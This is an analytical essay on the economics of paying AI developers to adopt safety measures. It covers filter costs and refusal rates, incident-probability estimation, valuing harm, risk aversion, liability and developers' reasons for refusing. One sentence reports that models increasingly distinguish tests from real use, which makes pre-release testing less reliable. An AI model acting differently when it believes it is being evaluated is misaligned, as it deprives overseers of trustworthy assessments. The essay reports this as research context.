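Developers publish some of the costs that would go into a real tree, though rarely in dollars. The best figures are for filters, which are usually smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on Anthropic's first version of such a filter, reports that it increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few, the true increase could plausibly be 50% larger.

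Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a much cheaper design. A simple check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a more powerful filter. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to computing costs for its Opus 4.0 model. In a month of use on another model, Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. If a model cost $100 million a year to run, the filter's computing bill would have fallen from $23.7 million to about $1 million. The second design came about a year after the first, so a multi-year subsidy based on the original cost would soon have been far too high.

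A filter's burden also depends on how cautious the developer makes it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately set the model's cybersecurity filter to block many requests that were probably harmless. The technology website Tech Jack Solutions reports an early figure from Anthropic that Fable 5's filters sent users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That upper limit is a hundred times the earlier system's 0.05%, although the earlier figure counts queries rather than sessions. In August, Anthropic cut these switches in biology by about 85%, mostly by defining harmless uses in more detail and retraining the filter.

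OpenAI has made a similar trade-off. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on one version block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can inconvenience harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Its developer guide, *Cybersecurity checks*, says the checks may flag legitimate security work, though OpenAI expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic.

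None of the figures above measures lost profit. A wrongly refused request reduces profit only if the customer pays less or leaves because of it. The losses could be large. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so losing 1% of a month's sales would reduce its revenue by about $56 million. Profit would fall by less, because serving fewer customers takes less computing.

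Delays are harder to price, since a company can keep selling its older models while it tests a new one. Sales can also be interrupted after a release. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government imposed export controls on it because of a report about a weakness in its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. It later found that less capable models could also do the work that had caused the concern. A realistic tree would therefore include a branch in which the government interrupts sales without any incident. Since this happened to a model with unusually strong safeguards, the branch belongs under both options.

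Spending on evaluation and security is the least visible cost. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's safeguards, and it planned a team to watch for reports of new weaknesses around the clock. It has also promised staff and computing power for government testing, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic's announcements don't include the cost of any of this work. Someone designing a subsidy would have to ask for internal accounts, and a developer hoping to receive it would have a reason to make its costs look high.

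### Where the probabilities could come from

The probability of an incident is harder to estimate than the cost of a filter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the main kinds of evidence: data on how people use AI systems, incident reports, tests of what the systems can do, and studies of how much they help people cause harm. It describes the models that combine this evidence as at an early stage compared with those in other safety-critical industries.

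Each kind of evidence has gaps. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal uses of AI such as scams and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity is limited. Pre-release tests have become less reliable because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. For possible future harms, Bengio and colleagues drew on scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute.

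When there are no past cases to count, probabilities usually come from expert judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from the experts' view and revise it as evidence arrives. Suppose the experts put the probability of an incident at 0.02, and their view is given the same weight as 50 observed releases with one incident. After 25 actual releases without an incident, the estimate would fall to 1 in 75, or about 0.013. That estimate still depends mostly on the experts' original view, and the paper warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent or much-discussed failure.

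The most detailed published attempt to put numbers on one of these risks is a set of nine models of cyberattacks by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by highly capable institutions. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

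If 100 attackers each made 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $400,000 of damage per success, the expected loss would be $40 million a year. If AI increased each of these four factors by 20%, the loss would rise to about $83 million. Overestimating each factor by 20% would likewise roughly double the estimate.

To estimate how AI changes the factors, Murray and colleagues asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity tests. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. For a scenario in which criminals hold a smaller company's data to ransom, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. A computer simulation drew values at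 random from their ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

The process took so much time that the human experts covered only this one scenario. For the rest, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. In the shared scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total losses than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

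In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 appeared to increase expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses appeared to fall in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which left out some of the worst cases. The human experts' ranges were not always a good guide to their uncertainty either. Experts whose guesses were further from the group average should have given wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width averaged only 0.38. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

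Even precise estimates of this kind would not be enough to complete the developer's tree, because the models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, while the designer needs to know how much one company's safety measure reduces the harm. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimates by the chance that an attacker can get that access, which a good filter would lower. The designer would also have to allow for attackers who switch to another company's model.

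Some researchers doubt that this kind of calculation suits AI. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* cites an argument by Dobbe that the standard engineering approach may be inappropriate because AI failures come from complicated interactions between people, organisations and software, rather than from parts breaking at random. If so, a list of separate steps with a probability for each could miss the most important kinds of failure.

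### Why drug trials give better numbers

In a drug trial, researchers give one group of patients the new treatment and another group the old one, so they can attribute the difference in results to the drug. They can't make the same comparison for an AI model's filter, because they can't observe what would have happened if the same model had been released without it. Researchers can run smaller experiments that compare how well people do a harmful task with and without AI, but Murray and colleagues note that these are expensive, and impractical for something like state espionage. The experiments also cover only existing systems.

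Serious incidents are also rare. In the invented example, the safer version reduces the chance of an incident from 2% to 0.5%. A trial would need about 860 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A drug company can recruit that many patients, but no developer releases close to that many major models. A developer with ten releases and no incidents could not rule out a 25% chance of an incident per release at the same significance level.

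A drug's chemical formula also stays the same, so a trial can remain useful for decades. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for updating estimates of AI risk, emphasises that a model's risk may change with its data, computing resources or deployment. The "state of the art" that Murray and colleagues analysed was only eight months old when Anthropic released Mythos 5, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

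A designer is likely to know much more about a safety measure's drawbacks than about how much harm it prevents, because the drawbacks are easier to test. For example, a developer can run a filter on a sample of ordinary traffic and count the refusals.

### When the probabilities are unknown

A designer who cannot defend a single probability can use a range. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes how a cautious regulator could use the upper end, while one trying to avoid unnecessary requirements could use the lower end. Doing the calculation with both ends is more informative because it shows whether the decision changes.

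Suppose the chance of an incident after releasing now is between 1% and 5%. The developer's expected profit from releasing now is then between 89.1 and 85.5, which is always more than the safer version's 81. The two would be equal only if the chance were 10%. The developer's ranking therefore hardly depends on the chance of an incident, which is the most uncertain number in the tree. The expected cost to other people, however, is five times as high at 5% as at 1%.

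The incident probability for the safer version should vary with the probability for releasing now. If the filter and extra testing prevent three-quarters of incidents, a range of 1% to 5% for releasing now becomes 0.25% to 1.25% for the safer version. Comparing the highest figure for one option with the lowest for the other would exaggerate the uncertainty about how much the filter and testing reduce incidents.

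Ranges also matter because of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, which stood out among the Spanish neurologists. Risk aversion applies even when the odds are known. A thought experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg separates the two. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the mixture can explain that preference for both colours, because the second urn can't hold fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones. Risk aversion can't explain it either, since both bets offer the same prize.

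In a simple model of ambiguity aversion, a developer values each option at the least favourable probability in its range. Suppose the chance of making nothing from the safer version is between 5% and 20%, instead of exactly 10%, and strong sales remain twice as likely as weak ones. Profit averages 90 when the safer version succeeds, so its expected profit is between 72 and 85.5. Using the worst figure for each option, the developer would compare 72 for the safer version with 85.5 for the other. The safer version would look 13.5 worse, nearly twice the original gap of 7.2, even though this developer is neutral towards risk when it knows the odds.

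The distinction affects what a designer can do about the refusal. If a trial with a few customers showed that the chance of making nothing was 10%, the ambiguity-averse developer would raise its valuation of the safer version from 72 to 81, and the gap would shrink to 4.5. A developer that was only risk-averse, and had assumed 10% from the start, would not change its mind. Smith's method cannot represent this effect, because it gives every outcome a known probability before applying the weights.

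Ambiguity aversion could also favour safety if the developer had to pay for the harm. An incident would then cost the developer a great deal, so assuming the worst about its probability would count heavily against releasing now. As long as other people bear the cost, the developer has more reason to worry about uncertain sales than about the uncertain chance of an incident.

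## Valuing avoided harm without a health budget

In the invented example, an incident costs other people $2 billion. Setting a figure like that requires deciding how to convert deaths, thefts and disruption into money, and how much the public should pay to avoid them. Health economists make both decisions with the threshold λ, whose meaning is clearest when the budget is fixed.

### What the threshold means in a health service

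When a health service with a fixed budget pays for a new drug, it has less to spend on other patients. λ can therefore stand for what the service already pays for its last QALY, because other patients lose health at that rate when money moves to the drug. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* reports an estimate for England's National Health Service (NHS) of 773 QALYs for every £10 million, or £12,936 per QALY. At that rate, if the NHS spends £3 million on a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY, the drug's patients gain 100 QALYs and other patients lose about 232.

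The official threshold is much higher. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses which medicines the NHS in England should fund, used a standard range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for two decades. According to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, the range rose to between £25,000 and £35,000 on 1 April 2026, after the change was confirmed on 1 December 2025. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result, on top of about 70. For very rare diseases, it uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000.

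The government raised the range as part of a trade agreement with the United States, not because of new evidence about what a QALY costs the NHS. In *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) object that a threshold set this way no longer shows whether a drug does more good than the care it displaces. They cite an estimate that spending an extra £1 billion a year on new medicines would lead to about 4,500 more deaths a year elsewhere in the NHS. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, is more sympathetic. It argues in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* that ministers may be the right people to set the threshold, because it should reflect public priorities, including innovation and economic growth.

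On that second view, λ is what society is willing to pay for health, regardless of what the money could have achieved elsewhere. Smith also describes λ as willingness to pay. The value of λ can differ greatly between the two meanings, and someone designing a subsidy for AI safety can readily use only one of them.

### What AI safety lacks

A subsidy for AI safety would not come from a fixed budget with a known rate of return. The money might come from higher taxes, borrowing or another department, and what the public gave up would depend on the source. There is also no single payer. Governments, insurers and charities could each have their own limit, and each could hold back in the hope that another would pay.

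AI safety also has no equivalent of the QALY. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes measuring expected harm from misuse, but in a different unit for each kind of risk. The unit for cyberattacks is dollars. The evidence on biological weapons was too limited to support a number, and the proposed threshold for AI that automates AI research depends on the speed of progress instead of harm. A designer could use these measures to compare two cybersecurity filters, but not to choose between a cybersecurity filter and a biological one.

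Much of the harm also crosses borders. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an estimate of $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. A payer that counted only those losses would start from a total about one-thirtieth as large, partly because many victims never report the crime and partly because many live in other countries.

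Finally, a patient can lose only so many QALYs, but the damage from an AI incident has no obvious upper limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an incident costing $1 billion, a 0.1% chance of one costing $10 billion, a 0.01% chance of one costing $100 billion, and so on. Each of these incidents adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total depends on how many the analyst includes. If the probabilities fell more slowly than the damage rose, the total would depend mostly on the largest incident included, which is the one analysts understand least.

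### Putting a price on lives

Government agencies that regulate safety already have a measure of willingness to pay, the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation puts it at $14.2 million for 2025. This is a price for small reductions in risk, not for the life of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

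Spread over 40 remaining years, $14.2 million is $355,000 a year, several times the top of NICE's standard range. The American figure measures what people would pay for safety, while the lower British estimates measure what a health service can buy with its next pound, which helps explain the gap. Taking λ from one tradition rather than the other could easily reverse a designer's decision about a safety measure.

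The value of a statistical life can justify paying for a measure that prevents a predictable number of deaths among the payer's own citizens. By this standard, a $2 billion incident is equivalent to about 141 deaths. The value of a statistical life does not help in valuing stolen data or lost privacy, and it makes little sense for the largest catastrophes because the surveys and wage data behind it concern small risks to individuals. Multiplied by eight billion people, it comes to about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year.

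Agencies can also stop putting a money value on lives saved. The US Environmental Protection Agency decided to do this in January 2026 for limits on two air pollutants, on the grounds that its estimates were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*. Estimates of the deaths that an AI filter prevents are far more uncertain.

### Jones's estimate for existential risk

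*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applied the same kind of value to human extinction. Jones starts by calculating that if a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year of US output per person, about $85,000. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arise, it would be 5–10% of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

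The full model has one representative person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The risk arises once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Some of it is unavoidable, and each extra year's worth of GDP spent removes a constant fraction of the rest. In effect:

remaining risk = initial risk × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(years of GDP spent)]

Here φ is the share of the risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share removed by spending one year's GDP. Jones's main case sets the initial risk at 1% and both φ and ξ at 0.5, and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

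Because none of these inputs is measured, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, such as zero to 2% for the initial risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

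However, the main result conflicts with Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and cut the chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The conflict arises because one unit of income in the model covers ten years, but the 180 units assigned to a life are single years of consumption.

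Putting both on the same scale divides the value of a life by ten, which changes the answer as much as dividing the risk by ten would. The published 15.8% is therefore correct for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% that Jones gives for a risk of 0.5% is correct for a risk of 5%. At a risk of 1%, the best spending in the main case is zero, because even the first dollar returns only about 40 cents. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%.

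There is still a case for large spending after this correction. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though those answers were not limited to the next ten years. Giving weight to one future generation, as Jones does in a variant, would also justify spending about 5% of GDP on a risk of 1%. But the claim that a 1% risk is enough on purely selfish grounds does not follow from the main case.

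Cheaper ways of reducing the risk would also change the answer. Jones's ξ describes the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, and some measures could reduce the risk much more per dollar. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without the longtermist view that the welfare of far-future generations should dominate policy.

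In Jones's model, a higher risk is a reason to spend more because the danger passes after one period. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, study a risk that continues every year and find that a higher risk makes people less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. Preventing one danger is worth less when others are likely to follow. With a constant population and an extinction risk of 1% a year, humanity can expect about 100 more years, and lowering the risk to 0.9% adds 11. If the risk is 2%, humanity can expect 50 years, and lowering it to 1.9% adds fewer than three.

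Even a sound estimate of this kind would be a total for a whole country. It could support creating a large fund, but it could not show that a particular developer's filter deserves a share. Jones leaves the choice of policy open but suggests, as one possibility, a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Setting a cap and ranking the options

A government could create the missing budget by setting aside a fixed sum for AI safety, then fund the proposals that avoid the most harm per dollar. Suppose an agency has $40 million. One proposal would avoid $60 million of expected harm for $15 million, and another would avoid $50 million for $20 million. The safer version in the invented example would avoid $30 million for a payment of $18.9 million, the minimum that one risk-averse developer would accept. The agency would fund the first two proposals and have only $5 million left, which is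 too little for the third, even though the third would avoid more harm than it costs.

The cap brings back a threshold based on what the money could do elsewhere. To displace either funded proposal, a new one would have to avoid more than $2.50 of harm per dollar. If every proposal dealt with the same kind of harm, the agency could rank them by, say, frauds prevented per dollar, without putting a monetary value on the harm. Ranking works less well with large, indivisible projects, because the agency may be left with money it can't use. Ranking also favours developers who will accept small payments, whether or not their safety measures use fewer resources.

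Ranking doesn't determine how large the cap should be. The closest thing to a rule is a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb on information security, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to the control of AI agents. Under certain assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss without protection. In the invented example, the expected harm from releasing now is 0.02 × 2,000 = $40 million, so the limit would be about $15 million. Paying $18.9 million to avoid $30 million of harm exceeds that limit, but is still worthwhile if there is no better use for the money. The rule depends on assumptions about diminishing returns, which a single all-or-nothing measure need not satisfy.

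### Whose attitude to risk should count?

The methods so far all multiply harm by its probability, as a risk-neutral payer would. In the classic defence of this practice, *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government can spread a project's gains and losses over so many taxpayers that the cost of bearing the risk almost disappears.

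Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining or losing $100 million, and satisfaction grows with the square root of income. If 10,000 people with incomes of $50,000 share the project, each could gain or lose $10,000 and would pay about $500 to avoid the gamble, for a total of $5 million. If 100 million people share it, each could gain or lose $1, and they would pay only about $500 in total.

Arrow and Lind's argument for risk neutrality requires each person's share to be small and the project's result to be unrelated to the rest of the economy. The cost of a $19 million subsidy easily meets these conditions. The harm it is meant to prevent may not, because the victims of an incident bear most of it unless someone compensates them. If a catastrophe hits everyone at once, no one is unaffected and able to share the loss, and it comes when people are least able to bear it. Growiec and Prettner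 make a related point about extinction, which is that a family or community can survive the deaths of individuals but not the death of everyone. Arrow and Lind's argument therefore supports risk neutrality about the money spent on prevention, but not about the catastrophe.

It also assumes that people are risk-averse because each extra dollar is worth less to them. Someone with the weighting function r(p) = p² who considered the project on its own would value an even chance of gaining or losing $1 at −1 + 2 × 0.25 = −$0.50. A hundred million such people would together pay $50 million to avoid the project, and so would 10,000 people with $10,000 each at stake. Spreading the risk would not reduce this total unless people considered the risk together with the many unrelated risks in their lives. The theory Smith uses to explain the clinician's reluctance therefore weakens a standard reason for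 treating the manager's risk-neutral view as correct.

In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, Thoma (2025) argues against imposing risk neutrality even when risks average out. Suppose one treatment gives every patient 2 QALYs, while another gives each patient an even chance of 5 or none. For 10,000 patients, the risky treatment will almost certainly produce more health, about 25,000 QALYs against 20,000, but every patient might prefer the safe one. Thoma points out that health economists defer to patients when measuring how bad an illness is, but ignore their attitudes to risk.

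Thoma considers several defences of this practice. One is that risk aversion is irrational, but a sick person who prefers a certain improvement to a gamble seems to make no mistake. The best argument for neutrality is that cautious people lose out over many small gambles, but few people face life-changing treatments often enough for that to apply. Another defence is that policymakers should care only about total health. Thoma replies that health matters because it is good for individuals, so a predictable total does not show that a policy is good for the people whose health is being added up. Thoma also rejects leaving risk to a later stage of policymaking, since nobody else would have the information to assess it. Finally, Thoma rejects treating neutrality as a natural compromise, since most evidence finds more aversion than attraction to risk.

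To address this concern, the economists Darius Lakdawalla and Charles Phelps have developed a method called generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness. As Thoma describes it, the method can value an improvement in a patient's quality of life less the healthier the patient already is. On a square-root scale, for example, raising quality of life from 0.25 to 0.5 counts for about one and a half times as much as raising it from 0.75 to 1. A treatment that protects patients from very poor health then scores better than its average result would suggest.

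The adjustment reflects the aversion of patients, who live with the results, whereas Smith's payment compensates the clinician, who chooses the treatment. For AI, the public is in the patients' position. If the public weighted outcomes with r(p) = p², a 2% chance of an incident would have a weight of 3.96%, and a 0.5% chance almost 1%. Cutting the chance from 2% to 0.5% would then be worth about $59 million to the public instead of $30 million. Deferring to the public's caution therefore strengthens the case for a safety measure, while deferring to the developer's weakens it.

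Whether the developer's caution should count depends on its source. If founders have most of their wealth in the company and would suffer from an uncertain income, the risk is a real loss to them. If the caution comes from a manager's fear of blame or a mistake about the odds, it is a bias. The designer may have to pay to overcome it but should not count it as a loss to society. Shareholders who own many companies are like Arrow and Lind's taxpayers, so a risk to one company's profits should do them little harm.

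### The social accounts of the example

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) measures social value as a firm's profit minus the expected loss to outsiders. In the invented example, social value is $48.2 million (88.2 − 40) for releasing now and $71 million (81 − 10) for the safer version. The safer version reduces expected harm by $30 million and profit by $7.2 million, so society gains $22.8 million.

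The payment itself doesn't change this total, because it moves money from taxpayers to the developer. Raising the money does have a cost, since taxes discourage some work and investment. Suppose that each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents. The accounts then depend on how the designer treats the developer's aversion to risk:

| | Aversion is a bias | Aversion is a real cost |
|---|---|---|
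| Expected harm avoided | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Lost profit | −7.2 | −7.2 |
| Cost to the developer of bearing risk | 0 | −11.7 |
| Gain before the cost of taxation | 22.8 | 11.1 |
| Cost of raising 18.9 in taxes | −5.7 | −5.7 |
| Final gain | 17.1 | 5.4 |

The 11.7 is the part of the minimum payment that exceeds the lost profit. If it compensates the developer for a real burden, that burden is a loss to society. If it only overcomes a bias, the developer keeps it as extra profit, which still counts as a gain. A government that ignored the developer's profits would also arrive at 11.1, because the rest of the public avoids 30 of harm and pays 18.9.

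A national government might count only the harm to its own residents. If that were a quarter of the total, the benefit would drop from 30 to 7.5. That would barely cover the developer's lost profit, and adding the cost of taxation would produce a net loss. Several countries might each decline to pay for a measure that was worth funding jointly.

The uncertain chance of an incident matters even more. If releasing now has a 5% chance of causing one, and the safer version still prevents three-quarters of incidents, the gain before the cost of taxation is 70.5. If the chance is 1%, the result is a gain of 6.9 if the developer's aversion is a bias and a loss of 5.7 if it is a real cost. At the low end of the range, the designer can't tell whether the safer version is worth having without knowing why the developer refuses it.

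## Finding out why a developer declines a safety measure

A developer may turn down a safety measure because it expects to earn less, or because its earnings would become less certain. It may have no reason to count the harm the measure would prevent, since that harm falls on others. Or it may fear that a rival will overtake it in the meantime. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and they all lead to the same refusal. Smith designed the payment to clinicians to address only one of these reasons, the dislike of uncertain results.

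Each reason should leave different evidence, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Reason for refusing | Evidence that would reveal it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected profit | Internal forecasts show a lower average profit, and the developer accepts a payment equal to the difference | A payment that covers the cost |
| Riskier profit | The developer refuses even when the average is as high or higher, and turns down similar gambles elsewhere in its business | Taking over some of the risk, for example with a profit guarantee |
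| External harm | The developer guards against losses it would pay for, but not against equally likely losses to others | Liability, compulsory insurance or a tax on the harm |
| Fear of falling behind | The developer would adopt the measure if its rivals had to do the same | A rule or agreement that covers all the main developers |

External harm leads a developer to refuse a safety measure only if the measure also lowers its profits. A developer that cared nothing for other people would still adopt a filter that raised its profits, but it would have no reason to adopt one that lowered them. Some refusals need no remedy, because the measure would reduce profit by more than the harm it avoided. In the invented example, this would be true if the safer version avoided $5 million of harm instead of $30 million, since it loses $7.2 million of profit.

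A developer's actions are better evidence of its reasons than its statements, since a developer that hopes for a subsidy may exaggerate its caution and one that hopes to avoid a rule may exaggerate the threat from rivals. Comparing how the same company responds to two measures can help. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but to slow the development of more powerful models only if the rest of the industry does too. On that reading, fear of falling behind deters Anthropic from slowing down alone but not from admitting evaluators.

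Anthropic also tells investors that delaying or restricting a release for more testing could affect its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Like other warnings in the filing, this is weak evidence of how the company makes decisions. A developer spending longer on testing whenever a rival's launch slipped would be stronger evidence.

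Suppose an agreement among developers removed most of the danger from rivals in the invented example. It cuts the safer version's chance of commercial failure from 9.5% to 1.5%, and strong sales remain twice as likely as weak ones. The safer version's expected profit would then rise from $81 million to $88.2 million, the same as for releasing now. The agreement would remove the whole expected cost of the safety measure without any subsidy.

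### The cost part and the risk part of the payment

Without such an agreement, a risk-neutral developer would adopt the safer version for $7.2 million, the difference in expected profit. A developer with r(p) = p² needs more. The worst result of either option is a profit of zero, so the risk-weighted values, in millions of dollars, are:

release now = 90 × 0.98² = 86.4

safer version = 70 × 0.9² + 30 × 0.6² = 67.5

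The minimum payment is therefore 18.9. Of this, 7.2 is the cost part, which any developer facing this tree would need. The other 11.7 is the risk part, which arises because the developer values the safer version at 13.5 less than that version's expected profit, but values releasing now at only 1.8 less than the expected profit from doing so.

A designer can check the cost part against sales forecasts and accounts. The risk part is much harder to verify because it depends on the developer's attitude. If r(p) = p^1.2, for instance, the risk part would be only 2.7 and the whole payment 9.9.

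In this example, risk aversion raises the price of adoption but doesn't cause the refusal, since a risk-neutral developer would also refuse without payment. Risk aversion would be the cause if strong sales were worth 115 instead of 100. The safer version would then earn 90 on average, slightly more than releasing now, so a risk-neutral developer would choose it. The developer with r(p) = p² would value it at only 72.9 and still need a payment of 13.5 to adopt it. In that case, the developer is the closest equivalent to Smith's clinician.

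A risk-seeking developer might need no payment even with the original figures. With r(p) = √p, the safer version is worth 89.6 and releasing now is worth 89.1, because this developer gives extra weight to the 60% chance of strong sales.

### How liability reverses the effect of risk aversion

These figures assume that the developer pays nothing for the $2 billion of harm that an incident causes. If it had to pay for all of it, the values would be:

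| Developer's attitude | Release now, no liability | Safer version, no liability | Release now, full liability | Safer version, full liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, r(p) = p² | 86.4 | 67.5 | 7.2 | 47.6 |
| Risk-neutral | 88.2 | 81.0 | 48.2 | 71.0 |
| Risk-seeking, r(p) = √p | 89.1 | 89.6 | 69.0 | 84.6 |

The risk-averse developer now prefers the safer version by about 40, compared with about 23 for the risk-neutral one. Its aversion to risk hasn't changed, but its worst outcome is now a $2 billion bill, which the safer version makes less likely. Without liability, the worst outcome was a year with no profit, which the safer version made more likely.

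The central difference from medicine is that a cautious clinician takes the patient's possible death into account, while a developer that faces no liability is cautious only to protect its own sales.

Smith notes that health researchers also use "risk-averse" to describe doctors who order too many tests. For an AI developer, extra testing is a safety measure, so this kind of caution would help the public. In Smith's analysis, risk-averse people can also adopt the new technology sooner than risk-neutral ones, but Smith sets that case aside because it creates no need for compensation. Full liability would produce that case in the example.

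Liability for part of the harm could be enough to make a developer adopt the safer version. If developers had to pay less than $480 million after an incident, both a risk-neutral developer and a risk-averse one with r(p) = p² would release now. Between $480 million and about $640 million, only the risk-neutral developer would adopt the safer version. Above about $640 million both would adopt it, and from about $800 million the risk-averse developer would prefer it more strongly than the risk-neutral one.

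Risk aversion therefore leads a developer to decline a safety measure only when the measure makes the developer's own profits riskier and others bear most of the worst losses. If either condition fails, the developer is declining for another reason, which a payment for risk aversion does not address.

### Whether AI developers are risk-averse

Trout assumes in a footnote, as a working assumption, that firms are typically risk-neutral. A good argument for this is that shareholders who own many companies can absorb the failure of one. According to Trout, large companies buy insurance because they want the insurer's help with preventing losses and handling claims. Buying insurance is therefore poor evidence that a developer is risk-averse.

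As a developer sells shares to the public, more of its owners are likely to be investors who may care little about one company's risks but a great deal about its average profit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes how new pressure for profits would test Anthropic's commitment to the public.

Shareholders rarely choose a launch date, however, and the managers who do may have most of their income and reputation tied to one company. Their choice depends a great deal on how the company pays them. Suppose a manager receives a bonus if the model in the example earns at least $70 million. The manager has a 98% chance of the bonus by releasing now and a 90% chance by releasing the safer version, and so has a reason to release now. If the bonus requires $100 million, the manager can get it only by releasing the safer version. A designer who looked only at the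 manager's choice could mistake the effect of the bonus scheme for the manager's own attitude to risk.

Managers may also focus on the short term. Trout cites sociological research finding that managers often resist spending on safety when it conflicts with profits. One explanation, from the sociologist John Downer, is that managers hold their posts for a few years and answer to investors every quarter, while very rare accidents will probably happen when someone else is in charge. This is a different problem from risk aversion, and guaranteeing the company's profits wouldn't solve it.

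Trout cites research finding that technology founders tend to be more tolerant of risk, more optimistic and more overconfident than other people, even though having even more of their wealth in one company should make them cautious. Venture capital reinforces these tendencies, since investors who back many start-ups can accept many failures in return for a few enormous successes. Competition may also favour companies that misjudge risk, because the company that builds a powerful system fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates its dangers.

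Overconfidence differs from risk aversion because it changes the probabilities a founder believes rather than how much weight the founder gives them. Suppose a founder thinks the chance of an incident is a tenth of what it really is. Even under full liability, they would expect the safer version to save only $3 million in damages, less than the profit it gives up, and would release now. Some people treat very small probabilities as zero, which would have the same effect. Better information, or a price set by someone outside the company, would help more than a payment for risk.

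The wish to keep a company in business can also look like risk aversion. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners lose all their future profits if their firm fails. Owners may take more care than is best for society if lawsuits are the main threat to the firm, but they take too little if the main threat is weak sales. Trout thinks that for many AI start-ups the more pressing danger is falling behind competitors.

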